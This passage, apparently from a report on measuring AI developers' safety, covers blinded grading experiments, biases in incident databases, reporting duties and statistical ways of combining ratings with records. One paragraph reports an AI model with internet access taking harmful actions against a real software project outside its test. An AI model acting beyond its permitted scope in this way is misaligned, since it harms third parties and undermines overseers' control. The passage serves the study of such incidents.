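|---|---|---|
| One file each; half the reviewers see the history | 172 | 172 |
| Nine files each; half the reviewers see the histories | 96 | 864 |
| Nine files each; every reviewer sees the history for about half of them | 10 | 90 |
| Nine files each, graded twice, with a history or a neutral page added before the second grade | 8 | 144 |

Adding files helps only a little in the second design, because a harsh reviewer rates all nine files harshly. Even with unlimited files, that design would need 43 reviewers in each group.

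In the third design, a crossover, one reviewer sees the histories for companies A to D and another sees them for companies E to I, so each reviewer's harshness affects both sides of the comparison and cancels out. The fourth design, which is the last step of the procedure, also cancels out a reviewer's settled opinion of each file. With this design, seven reviewers with nine files each would give about a 75% chance of detecting the effect.

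The medical trials offer some evidence that such pairing improves precision. In the 12 trials with suitable data, Hróbjartsson and colleagues found that accounting for both assessors having judged the same patients cut the standard error by a median of 25%. Without this adjustment, a trial would need about 78% more patients to be as precise.

The last two rows of the table assume that every reviewer reacts equally to a history. If their reactions vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the crossover needs about 20 reviewers and the last design about 18. All nine companies would also need a history bad enough to lower their grades, because a clean record might raise a grade and, in a simple average, offset a fall in another company's grade. Organisers who don't have nine such companies could write files on fictional ones, which no reviewer could recognise. Even a successful test would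 measure only the average effect, so it couldn't show whether a particular company's grade was too low.

### What blinding can't hide, and what it loses

Experts will recognise some companies no matter what the organisers remove, because safety frameworks are public and distinctively worded, and a specialist may have read them all. Medical researchers have a similar problem. Hróbjartsson and colleagues had to exclude trials in which X-rays showed the ceramic material used in the new treatment.

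Organisers can measure how well codes hide the companies' identities by asking reviewers to guess each company's name after giving it a first grade. With nine companies, random guesses would be right 11% of the time. If reviewers are right 70% of the time, the codes hide very little. Removing the incident history may still help, since a reviewer who recognises a company won't necessarily think of its accidents while reading about its testing.

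Staff could rewrite all the evidence in one format to make companies harder to recognise. But they know about the incidents too, and this could influence which facts they include. Reviewers from another field, such as aviation safety, would recognise fewer companies but might miss problems that an AI specialist would notice.

Removing incidents from a company's file can also remove evidence about its practices. The AI Safety Index's reviewers gave Alibaba Cloud credit for handling an incident properly, and a file with all incidents removed would have hidden that response. Organisers can sometimes describe a company's conduct without revealing the harm. For example, a file might state that a company found a fault, told its users within two days and switched off the feature, without mentioning whether anyone was hurt. In other cases the accident is the only sign that a safeguard was missing,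 so organisers can't include that evidence without revealing the accident.

A blinded grade can therefore be less accurate than one that makes good use of outcomes, as in the model in the first section. The grade that uses outcomes may be the better guide for a reader choosing between companies today, provided the reviewers didn't overreact to them. A researcher who wants to know whether careful companies have fewer accidents should use the blinded grade.

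## What incident and administrative records count

To test whether blinded grades predict accidents, a researcher also needs a reliable count of accidents. Accident records can be biased too, even though whether a crash happened is not a matter of opinion. A harm is recorded only if people notice it, report it and decide that it counts. News coverage, reputation and fear of blame can influence those people just as they influence raters.

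### From a harm to a record

A harm adds to a database's count only after six things have happened:

1. Detection. Someone notices the harm. A user who gets bad advice from a chatbot may never find out that it was bad.
2. Attribution. Someone connects the harm with an AI system. If a car crashes while a driver-assistance system is steering, the police may blame only the driver.
3. Recording. Someone writes it down, for example in a company's files or a police report.
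4. Disclosure. The company, a victim or a court makes it public.
5. Capture. The database's editors or software find the public report.
6. Scope. The event fits the database's definition of an incident.

Companies disclose few AI incidents themselves. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. Disclosure is incomplete even in aviation, where international rules call for public reports. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026) cites an industry finding that only 57% of 269 commercial accidents between 2018 and 2023 had a published final report.

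How many incidents a database records depends partly on how it collects them. The AI Incident Database relies on editors and public submissions, while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor groups news reports from around the world. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from a third database, AIAAIC, and 47 from the AI Incident Database. These figures exaggerate the difference if incidents that appeared in several databases were usually credited to the OECD, but a researcher who used only one database would still get a very different count depending on which one they chose.

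In the following invented example, a careful developer causes half as many harms as a careless one but looks for them harder.

| Invented figures | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | 500 | 1,000 |
| Detected | 400 | 400 |
| Attributed to AI | 300 | 200 |
| Recorded | 240 | 100 |
| Disclosed | 60 | 20 |
| Found by the database | 30 | 10 |
| Within its scope | 24 | 8 |

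The careful developer ends up with three times as many entries. The developers' own behaviour at the earlier stages reverses the ranking, since the database finds half of each developer's disclosed harms and accepts 80% of those it finds.

The six stages together determine what share of harms reach the database, so

count = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms that reach the database.

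A database's count of chatbot incidents can rise even as chatbots become less harmful per use. If the count triples in a year while chatbot use and the share of harms that reach the database both double, harm per use has changed by a factor of 3 / (2 × 2) = 0.75, a 25% drop.

Even harm per use depends partly on how customers supervise the system, not just on the developer's work. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, multiply the probability of a failure by the probability that the failure leads to harm and by the average severity of the harm. Suppose two systems each fail in 1% of tasks, but reviewers catch 90% of the first system's failures and 10% of the second's. If every uncaught failure causes harm, the first system causes harm in 0.1% of tasks and the second in 0.9%, although the two are equally reliable.

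### News reports and mandatory collision reports

Self-driving cars are a rare case where news-based incidents can be compared with an administrative record. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report any collision within ten days and the number of miles driven each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these collision reports with self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025.

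The database had at most 4 incidents in a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports in a month. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123. News can take time to appear, so Abraham and colleagues also shifted one series by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation was 0.199, with the news-based series two months behind, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

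They then sorted each month into one of six phases of risk, such as "rapid expansion", using each series separately. The series gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would give 9.7%. Cohen's kappa rescales agreement so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

Abraham and colleagues report an overlap of 85 months, but the dates they give are only 74 months apart, so their exact percentages may be slightly wrong.

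Even an unbiased sample of collisions this small would follow the true monthly numbers poorly, so journalists' choices don't explain all of the weak agreement. Suppose there are 10 collisions a month on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and every collision has the same 6% chance of reaching the database. The covariance between the true monthly count and the database's count is 0.06 × 5² = 1.5, and the variance of the database's count is 0.06² × 5² + 0.06 × 0.94 × 10 = 0.654. The correlation is therefore only 1.5 / (5 × √0.654) = 0.37.

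The measured correlation is lower than that, but with about six years of monthly data, its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.34. Sparse data could therefore explain much of the result, though probably not all of it. They also limit the kappa. The database had no incidents in 54% of months, while the state had at least one collision every month, so the two series could have agreed on the phase in at most 46% of months.

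The series also seem to cover different events. The news-based series includes crashes of Tesla cars under human supervision and some incidents outside California, which Abraham and colleagues filtered out only in a later step. Its monthly count is a poor guide to collisions for anyone who wants to use the database to measure safety, whether the main problem is small numbers, scope or news judgment.

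Abraham and colleagues also divided the news-based incidents by miles driven. The number of incidents stayed flat from December 2020 to November 2024, while the rate per mile appeared to fall. They attribute the number of incidents to growth in driving rather than worsening safety. But the fall in the rate could easily be chance (p = 0.274), so the data don't show that the cars became safer.

They argue that experts can still learn a lot by reading the entries. From the database alone, they identified Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023 as the points at which risk changed, and they report that these points matched important changes in the statistical series. However, they had already analysed the collision reports, so hindsight may have guided their choices. A fair test would be to give the entries to experts who hadn't seen the collision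 reports, just as a panel can grade a company's practices before learning its incident history.

Mandatory reports are the better record here, but they don't measure safety directly. A simple count gives equal weight to a test car rear-ended at a red light and one that hits a pedestrian.

### Harm per conversation

Nobody has to report a harmful conversation with a chatbot. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) combined public figures to estimate the number of such conversations. They counted a conversation as harmful if a US user sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged these or failed to discourage them. They measured exposure as the number of conversations in which users sought such support. They also searched the two main incident databases for matching entries.

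| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| Entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Estimated exposure | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Harm per exposure | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 times |

According to the estimates, each conversation became less likely to be harmful, and the number of harmful conversations increased much less than the number of database entries. Someone who looked only at the databases would think chatbots had become far more dangerous.

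The estimates depend on four assumptions:

- Each week, 0.15% of users have a relevant conversation. OpenAI published this figure for ChatGPT in October 2025, and Mengesha and colleagues applied it to every chatbot in both years.
- Chatbots responded badly in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, in 20% during August and September, and in 8% from October. These are approximate figures from OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT on "challenging" conversations.
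- The number of weekly US users of all chatbots rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. Mengesha and colleagues worked this out from ChatGPT's worldwide users, its share of web traffic and the proportion of its users in the US, filling gaps with straight lines.
- Each of the relevant users has one such conversation a week.

The fall in harm per exposure comes almost entirely from the second assumption. The same user numbers go into both the harm and the exposure estimates, so errors in them largely cancel. The 0.60 for 2024 is the assumed rate of bad responses, and the 0.33 for 2025 is the average of the three assumed rates, weighted by monthly users. The improvement therefore reflects OpenAI's account of its own newer models. It began only in August 2025, so the average for the year hides a sudden change.

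Other companies may not have improved as much. If other chatbots had a third of the conversations and kept responding badly in 60% of them throughout 2025, harm per exposure would have been (2/3 × 0.33) + (1/3 × 0.60) = 0.42. There would have been about 5 million harmful conversations instead of 4 million, and harm per exposure would still have fallen by 30%, instead of 44%.

The totals are less reliable than the ratio. A figure of 243 million weekly users would be about 70% of the US population, which is probably too high because it counts people once for each chatbot they use. Challenging test conversations may also produce more bad responses than ordinary ones. The totals don't estimate how many people chatbots injured, because a bad response doesn't always hurt anyone.

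Mengesha and colleagues gave each estimate a rough margin of error and calculated a 59% chance that exposure had risen while harm per exposure had fallen, and a 10% chance that both had risen. The remaining 32% represents cases too close to classify. This caution is reasonable because the figures depend heavily on one company.

The database entries aren't comparable with one another either. Of the 12 in the AI Incident Database for 2025, six described individual people, three described safety tests of chatbots, and three were general accounts such as OpenAI's statement about its users. The software that read these entries estimated that they represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles from the OECD monitor's 77 entries for 2025, which left three separate cases. Similarly, in records of programmers' work, the measured gain from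 AI depended on whether researchers counted lines of code or finished releases.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by an AI insurance company, compares growth in AI incidents with growth in AI usage. Its incident index combines database entries, lawsuits and companies' own disclosures, and its usage index combines figures such as active users and business spending. From 2023 to 2025 the incident index grew 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80%. With any one data source left out, the ratio still fell by at least 69%.

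This ratio is harm per use multiplied by the share of harms that become public. It would also have fallen by 80% if harm per use had stayed the same and the share that became public had fallen by 80%. Trout and colleagues think AI's growing familiarity has made people less likely to report individual incidents, and that this outweighs the effect of greater media interest. If they are right, harm per use has fallen by less than 80%. Removing one source at a time would not reveal a decline in reporting that affected several sources at once.

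### Reports that follow the news

Aviation has collected safety reports for much longer than the AI industry has. Kolomiiets describes a study of US commercial aviation in which accidents helped to predict later voluntary reports of safety problems. This doesn't prove that the accidents caused the reports, but crews may well be more alert to danger, or more willing to report it, after a crash. An accident at one AI company could similarly lead employees and users elsewhere to report problems they would otherwise have ignored.

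Press coverage doesn't follow the number of accidents closely either. Van der Meer, Kroon and colleagues (2019), in *Mediatization and the disproportionate attention to negative news*, examined four Dutch newspapers from 1991 to 2015 and found that the share of articles about plane crashes rose while the number of crashes fell. Part of the rise may be due to a single disaster in 2014, when a missile brought down a flight from Amsterdam and killed 196 Dutch citizens. Much of the coverage from 2011 to 2015 concerned political conflict, with words such as "rebels" and "tribunal".

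*Do news media kill?* (2022), a study of American news, similarly found that attention to each fatal aviation accident rose from 1996 to 2017 as such accidents became rarer. A database built from news reports could therefore show more incidents, or more detail about each one, while safety was improving.

News can affect exposure to a risk as well as reporting of it. Van der Meer and colleagues found that fewer passengers flew from the Netherlands in months with more coverage of crashes, while the number of crashes had no clear relationship with passenger numbers. In the American study, more coverage of aviation accidents was followed by more road traffic and more fatal road accidents. Both studies show only associations, but if people did switch from flying to driving, news about one risk changed the number of accidents recorded for another.

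A database can also prompt news coverage. Abraham and colleagues describe a 2026 blog post in which the AI Incident Database called fraud using deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* reported that a "study" had found such fraud "on an industrial scale". If articles like this lead readers to submit more cases, the database's publicity will increase its later counts.

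A fall in reports is equally hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* covers 2,079 voluntary reports by aviation workers. The foundation sees the decrease from the previous year as an encouraging sign of better safety, but plans to check whether "reporting fatigue" contributed. Pierobon (2026) argues in *Trusting the Process* that voluntary reporting works only if people believe their reports will bring a meaningful response. A company that ignores its employees' warnings could therefore receive fewer reports and appear to be getting safer.

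### Records that come from looking harder

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a 1990s study of eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson found more drug errors in units with better leadership, though she had expected fewer. According to a summary by Psych Safety, a website on workplace safety, investigators looked for errors over six months by reading patients' charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential reports from staff. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days, depending on the unit. The error rate had a 0.74 correlation with staff ratings of their nurse manager's coaching.

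Edmondson's explanation was that staff with better managers were more willing to report mistakes. Several results support this:

- Errors that investigators knew about only from voluntary reports had a correlation of 0.79 with coaching. For errors that also appeared in the chart review, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.
- Harmful drug reactions that involved no human error showed no relationship with leadership. These worked as a negative control, because staff had no mistake to hide.
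- A second researcher, who didn't know the error rates or the survey answers, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit clearly out of place.

With only eight units, the difference between 0.79 and 0.31 could easily be chance. Edmondson also acknowledged that she couldn't separate the errors staff made from the errors that came to light, so the study can't show whether the better-led units made fewer mistakes than the others, as many, or more. It still gives strong reason not to rank hospitals, or AI companies, by the number of mistakes they report.

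Trout and colleagues see the same problem in AI companies' figures. A company that invests more in detecting misuse will find more of it. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's content-moderation figures grew 5.1-fold while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold. If OpenAI also became better at finding misuse, actual misuse per message may have fallen much more than the recorded rate did. The moderation figures also include harms that OpenAI prevented, so an increase could partly reflect better protection.

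Outside testing can add to a developer's record. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, an Anthropic model with internet access took harmful actions against a real software project that was not part of the test. The institute reported that no harm resulted, and it and Anthropic both published accounts in October. The public knows about this behaviour because somebody ran the test and disclosed the result. If nobody tests a developer's models, or the results stay private, similar behaviour will leave no public record.

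A panel grading Anthropic should still consider the incident as evidence about the model. But it shouldn't treat another developer's lack of such incidents as evidence of safety without asking how much testing took place. Suppose testers run one developer's model 400 times and find 2 serious incidents, then run another's 20 times and find none. The first developer's observed rate is 0.5%, and a true rate above about 1.6% is unlikely. The second developer's true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%, because even at that rate, 20 runs would have a 5% chance of producing no incidents. Test runs are a form of exposure, so anyone comparing developers' test incidents needs to know how many runs there were and how hard the tests were.

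### Reporting duties

Mandatory reporting makes incident records depend less on a company's willingness to report, but few reporting duties are specific to AI. Mengesha and colleagues reviewed these duties as of May 2026. The table also includes crash reporting, which has produced the most usable data so far.

| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems | Serious incidents | National authorities |
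| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | EU AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control | State authorities |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control | State authorities |
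| US federal crash-reporting order | Makers and operators of cars with automated driving or driver assistance | Crashes that meet set criteria | Federal regulator, which publishes data |
| California's vehicle-testing rules | Companies testing self-driving cars | Collisions and miles driven | State regulator, which publishes data |

The first four rules will add little to what the public can count. The EU's rules don't require authorities to combine or publish the reports, and Mengesha and colleagues argue that the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious. The two state laws are even narrower and don't require developers to disclose incidents publicly, but SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires California to publish yearly anonymised summaries from 2027. The summaries could eventually show a trend, but not which developers have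 more incidents.

The number of official reports also depends on when the duty to report begins. The EU's rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Whenever a duty begins, the number of official reports will jump from zero even if the number of harms doesn't change. If the duty begins in different years for different products, there will be several such jumps.

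Companies' securities filings are another record, but they are meant for investors. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies disclosed the relevant type of risk in their filings for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to public information. A researcher who compared companies using these filings would learn mostly about risks that could cost the companies money.

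### When the threshold changes

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 narrowed the criteria. For example, companies no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle was towed. A fall in reports after that date may therefore reflect the new rule rather than safer cars.

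In the following invented example, the number of crashes rises by 25% after a similar change.

| Invented crashes per month | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Injury or airbag deployment | 40 | 50 |
| Towing only | 60 | 75 |
| All crashes | 100 | 125 |
| Crashes that companies must report | 100 | 50 |

The number of reports halves, although every kind of crash has become more common. A researcher can avoid this mistake by counting only crashes that companies had to report under both rules. These rose from 40 to 50, matching the true increase of 25%. The method works only if the old reports contain enough detail to apply the new criteria, and it still leaves out the 75 towing-only crashes that companies no longer report. More driving might explain the entire increase, so the researcher would still need to divide by miles driven before concluding that the cars had become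 less safe.

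## Combining ratings with records

Outcomes can bias ratings, and records miss many harms. Because ratings and records go wrong in different ways, combining them can give a better measure than either alone. But the two simplest methods, averaging them and subtracting one from the other, often make the measure worse.

### Counting the outcome twice

Averaging ratings with the record works well if the raters never saw the record. If they did, their ratings already include the outcome, and the average counts it twice.

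In the first section's model, the outcome is Y = Q + L (quality plus luck) and the rating is R = Q + cY + e. Here c is the contamination, e is the rater's error, and Q, L and e are independent with variance 1. Adding the two measures gives

R + Y = Q + (c + 1)Y + e.

This is the rating that someone with contamination c + 1 would have given. Adding the outcome to a blinded rating (c = 0) raises c to 1, the best value in this model. If the rater had already given the outcome the right weight (c = 1), adding it again raises c to 2, which gives the outcome too much weight.

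That lowers the correlation with quality only from 0.82 to 0.80, but it can be very unfair to a single developer. Suppose a developer of average quality (Q = 0) has bad luck (L = −2) and the rater makes no error. Then Y = −2 and, with c = 1, R = −2. An analyst who treats R and Y as independent, equally noisy measurements will estimate quality as (R + Y)/3 = −1.33. (Dividing by 3 rather than 2 moves the estimate towards zero, because most developers are near average.) But R already includes Y, so the best estimate is R/3 = −0.67, and the analyst has doubled the penalty for bad luck. The analyst will also be overconfident, expecting a typical error of 0.58 when it is 0.75.

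An index can count the same event twice even if it uses no outside record. This happens when a scandal lowers both a company's grade for harms and its grade for model testing, and the index averages the two grades.

### Subtracting too much

Brown and Perry (1994), in *Removing the Financial Performance Halo from Fortunes Most Admired Companies*, instead tried to remove the influence of past financial results from *Fortune* magazine's annual ratings of large American companies. They found that these results explained 55% of the variation in the 1991 survey. They predicted each company's rating from its finances and treated the difference between the actual and predicted ratings as a rating without that influence.

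In the model, this method removes real quality as well as contamination:

1. The best prediction of R from Y has a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of Y, which is (1 + 2c)/2 = c + ½.
2. Subtracting the prediction leaves R − (c + ½)Y = Q − ½Y + e = ½Q − ½L + e.
3. The variance of this remainder is ¼ + ¼ + 1 = 1.5, and its covariance with quality is ½.
4. Its correlation with quality is therefore 0.5/√1.5 = 0.41.

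An uncontaminated rating has a correlation of 0.71 with quality. A rating with c = 0.5 has a correlation of 0.80 with quality, and the attempt to clean it roughly halves that correlation. Step 2 cancels out the contamination, so the remainder is the same whether the raters ignored the outcome or relied on it heavily. The remainder also includes −½L, so of two equally good developers, the luckier one gets the lower score.

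Subtracting only cY would leave Q + e, the uncontaminated rating. But ratings and outcomes alone give only the combined slope, c + ½, and in real data nobody knows how much of it is contamination. An experiment can show how much, for instance by comparing reviewers' grades before and after they see a company's incident history. The 55% is ambiguous for the same reason. In the model, outcomes explain 25% of the variation (0.50²) even in ratings from people who don't know the outcomes.

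Later research on the *Fortune* ratings suggests that the part Brown and Perry removed was informative. In *Corporate reputation and sustained superior financial performance*, Roberts and Dowling (2002) also split companies' reputations into a part that past finances predicted and a remainder. Both parts were associated with lasting above-average profits. Roberts and Dowling tested future profits rather than good management, and a good reputation may itself raise profits by bringing in customers. Still, their result is evidence against treating the predicted part as pure bias.

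A correction can also go out of date. Flanagan, O'Shaughnessy and Palmer (2011), in *Re-Assessing the Relationship between the Fortune Reputation Data and Financial Performance*, found that the link between finances and the overall ratings was far weaker in newer data. A researcher who applied the 1991 formula to that data would have subtracted too much, even by Brown and Perry's standard.

Developers run into the same problem when they correct automated judges. A developer who knows that a judge is biased toward elaborate answers may add a term for elaboration to the Bradley–Terry model to estimate and remove the bias. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove that this can't work from comparisons alone if each answer has its own quality score and a fixed degree of elaboration. Lowering the quality score of every elaborate answer by one point and raising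 the bonus for elaboration by one point leaves the model's prediction for every comparison unchanged, so collecting more comparisons doesn't help.

The software still produces an estimate because it starts from the assumption that quality and elaboration are unrelated. In a test that Xu and colleagues built so that this was true, Llama-3.1-8B identified 50% of the five best answers without the correction and 82% with it. But the correction made results worse on two public datasets, SummEval and Nectar, where quality and length are more closely related. It also lowered the share from 86% to 79% for a simulated judge with no bias.

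Xu and colleagues offer two remedies. The developer can test the correction on at least ten answers of known quality and apply it only if it brings the scores closer to that quality. Or the developer can show the judge a short and an elaborate version of the same content, so that any difference in score must come from the style. Style is easier to correct for on Arena because each model there writes both long and short answers, but Arena's style control too can remove score differences that reflect real quality.

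### Adjusting for harsh and careless raters

Ratings also differ because some raters are harsher or more careless than others. A researcher should account for these differences before comparing ratings with records. *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) describes how V-Dem does this with a statistical model of each rater.

About five experts independently rate each country in each year. One question asks how far a state respects freedom from political killings, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (fully). Two experts who know the same facts may still choose different answers, because one person's "somewhat" is another's "mostly". The model handles this as follows:

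1. Each country has a true value z in a given year. A rater perceives z plus a random error, and the typical size of that error, σ, differs between raters.
2. Each rater also has personal thresholds, τ, between one grade and the next. The rater gives grade k if the perceived value lies between τ<sub>k−1</sub> and τ<sub>k</sub>.
3. The probability of grade k is therefore F((τ<sub>k</sub> − z)/σ) − F((τ<sub>k−1</sub> − z)/σ), where F(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.
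4. Software estimates all the true values, thresholds and error sizes together, by looking for those that best fit the grades that the experts actually gave.

The following invented raters all judge a case with a true value of 0.5.

| Rater | Thresholds | σ | "Low" | "Middle" | "High" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 16% | 68% | 16% |
| Harsh | 0.7 and 1.7 | 0.5 | 66% | 34% | <1% |
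| Careless | 0 and 1 | 2 | 40% | 20% | 40% |

With a plain average, a case scores lower if it happens to get a harsh rater. V-Dem's model treats a "low" from that rater as weaker evidence of a low value, and it gives very little weight to a careless rater's grades.

The software can estimate who is harsh only if raters judge some of the same cases. If every expert on Sweden were harsh and rated only Sweden, their harshness would look like a fault in Swedish democracy. V-Dem therefore asks some experts to rate a second country over a long period, and others to rate several countries for a single year. The single-year ratings caused odd jumps in countries' scores, so V-Dem now uses them only to compare the experts' standards. This uses some of the other experts' ratings twice, which Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge is double counting.

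An expert may give a country the same grade for 50 years based on a single judgment. Counting this as 50 separate ratings would make the expert look far too reliable, so V-Dem counts any period in which no expert changed a grade as one observation. Similarly, a reviewer of AI companies who copies a grade from the last edition hasn't supplied new evidence.

The model can't remove a bias that all the raters share. If an accident makes every reviewer perceive a company as 0.5 points worse, their grades will be the same as if its true quality had fallen by 0.5 points. Rater models therefore correct for disagreement between raters but can leave outcome contamination entirely in place.

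They also need a lot of data. A scale from A+ to F has 12 thresholds, so seven reviewers would have 84 between them. If all seven graded nine companies in one domain, they would supply only 63 grades. A small index could at most estimate how harsh each reviewer is overall.

### Scoring the same invented cases

Raters' standards are easier to compare when all the raters judge the same cases. An *anchoring vignette* is a short description of an invented case that every rater scores. V-Dem has used them since 2016. Each describes an imaginary country without naming a place or year, so experts need no special knowledge to score it. V-Dem tries to write vignettes that fall near the boundaries between grades.

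In this invented example, two reviewers grade three fictional AI companies out of 10.

| Fictional company | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Weak practices | 3 | 2 |
| Adequate practices | 5 | 3 |
| Strong practices | 7 | 6 |

Reviewer A then gives a real company, X, a grade of 5, and reviewer B gives another company, Y, a grade of 4. X's grade is the same as A's grade for the adequate vignette. Y's grade is a third of the way from B's grade for the adequate vignette to B's grade for the strong one, which on A's scale would be 5 + (⅓ × 2) = 5.7. So Y probably has better practices than X despite its lower grade. A single vignette could not have shown this, because B isn't equally harsh at every level.

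The adjustment assumes that reviewers understand the vignettes in the same way and grade them as they would grade real companies. V-Dem checks the first assumption by looking for vignettes that experts rank in different orders, and rewrites the worst of them. The second assumption is more doubtful for AI companies, because a fictional company has no reputation and so a vignette can't show that a reviewer is lenient towards a company they admire.

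Organisers can also use a vignette as the file in the earlier test for outcome contamination, in which only half the reviewers learn of an accident.

### Predicting ratings from observable facts

Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, used records to estimate what raters would have said if their standards had never changed. They were testing Little and Meng's suggestion that experts had become gloomier about democracy. Their method has four steps:

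1. Collect facts that need little judgment to record. They used 26, mostly about elections, such as the largest party's share of the vote, for 167 countries.
2. Train a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict experts' scores from these facts. They used only years before 2000, when few people were talking about democratic decline.
3. Predict the scores from 2000 onwards.
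4. Compare the predictions with the scores that the experts actually gave.

They did this for V-Dem's electoral index, Freedom House's ratings and Polity2, an older academic index. The table gives world averages on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Index | Year | Actual score | Predicted score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem | 2022 | 0.494 | 0.542 | −0.048 |
| Polity2 | 2018 | 0.705 | 0.705 | 0 |
| Freedom House | 2022 | 0.526 | 0.641 | −0.115 |

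V-Dem's score fell by 0.037 from its 2012 peak, while the prediction for it fell by only 0.011 from a 2017 peak. Freedom House's score fell by 0.060 from 2005, and the prediction for it fell by 0.011, again from 2017. Weitzel and colleagues conclude that democracy has stopped advancing and may have declined slightly. Little and Meng reply in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that this trend is almost identical to the one in their own index of objective facts.

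The gap for Freedom House opened around 2006, when the organisation reworded some of its questions and increased its number of analysts from 14 to 23. Weitzel and colleagues suspect that its standards changed then. Freedom House argues in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* that analysts' input must meet specific criteria before a score can change. This rule discourages changes based on vague impressions, but it doesn't keep scores comparable if the questions change.

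The gap is smaller for V-Dem and harder to interpret. Its scores for Hungary, India and Turkey fell further than the facts predicted. The experts may have been too pessimistic, or the facts may not reflect subtler ways of weakening democracy, as could also be true of Little and Meng's records. Weitzel and colleagues argue that these methods should still affect the facts, because silencing the press, for example, should win the ruling party more votes. But its vote may not rise if the government is losing support anyway.

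A more basic limitation is that the predictions inherit any bias in the ratings used for training. Suppose an AI index's reviewers had always taken a full grade off after a well-publicised accident, however careful the company was. A model trained on their grades would do the same, so its predictions would match the reviewers' later grades. Weitzel and colleagues accept that their method tests whether ratings are consistent over time, not whether they are valid. An AI index could reduce the problem by training the model on blinded grades, but it would first need many more companies and editions than any index has now.

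### Correcting many scores with a few audits

An automated judge can score thousands of outputs cheaply, but its errors may lean in one direction. People can audit a few outputs carefully, but a small audit gives an imprecise answer. *Prediction-powered inference* uses the audit to measure the judge's average error and then subtracts that error from the judge's overall score:

corrected pass rate = judge's pass rate − average error in the audit.

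Brown and Perry subtracted from the ratings everything the outcome could predict, including real quality. Here the audit provides the right answer for a sample, so the subtraction removes only error.

Suppose a judge passes 80% of 1,000 outputs from a model. People then audit a separate random sample of 100 outputs from the same model, and the judge scores these too.

| Audit of 100 outputs | Should pass | Should fail | Total |
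|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 68 | 14 | 82 |
| Judge fails | 2 | 16 | 18 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The judge has 14 false passes and 2 false fails, so its pass rate in the audit is (14 − 2)/100 = 12 percentage points too high. The corrected pass rate is 80% − 12% = 68%.

The standard error, which measures the typical size of chance errors in this estimate, has two sources:

- The 1,000 outputs are a sample. The variance of the judge's pass rate is 0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000 = 0.00016.
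- The audit is a smaller sample. The judge's error is +1 for a false pass, −1 for a false fail and 0 otherwise. Its variance is 0.16 − 0.12² = 0.1456, and dividing by 100 outputs gives 0.001456.

The total is 0.001616, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.040, or 4.0 percentage points. The audit alone gives a pass rate of 70% with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 points. An audit alone would need about 130 outputs to reach 4.0 points, so the judge's 1,000 scores reduce the error about as much as 30 extra audited outputs would.

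Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare this correction with two others. One is a tuned version:

corrected pass rate = audit's pass rate + λ × (judge's rate on the 1,000 − judge's rate in the audit).

Setting λ to 1 gives 70 + (80 − 82) = 68%, as before, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value depends on how closely the judge's ratings match the truth. Here the best value is about 0.65, which gives 69%.

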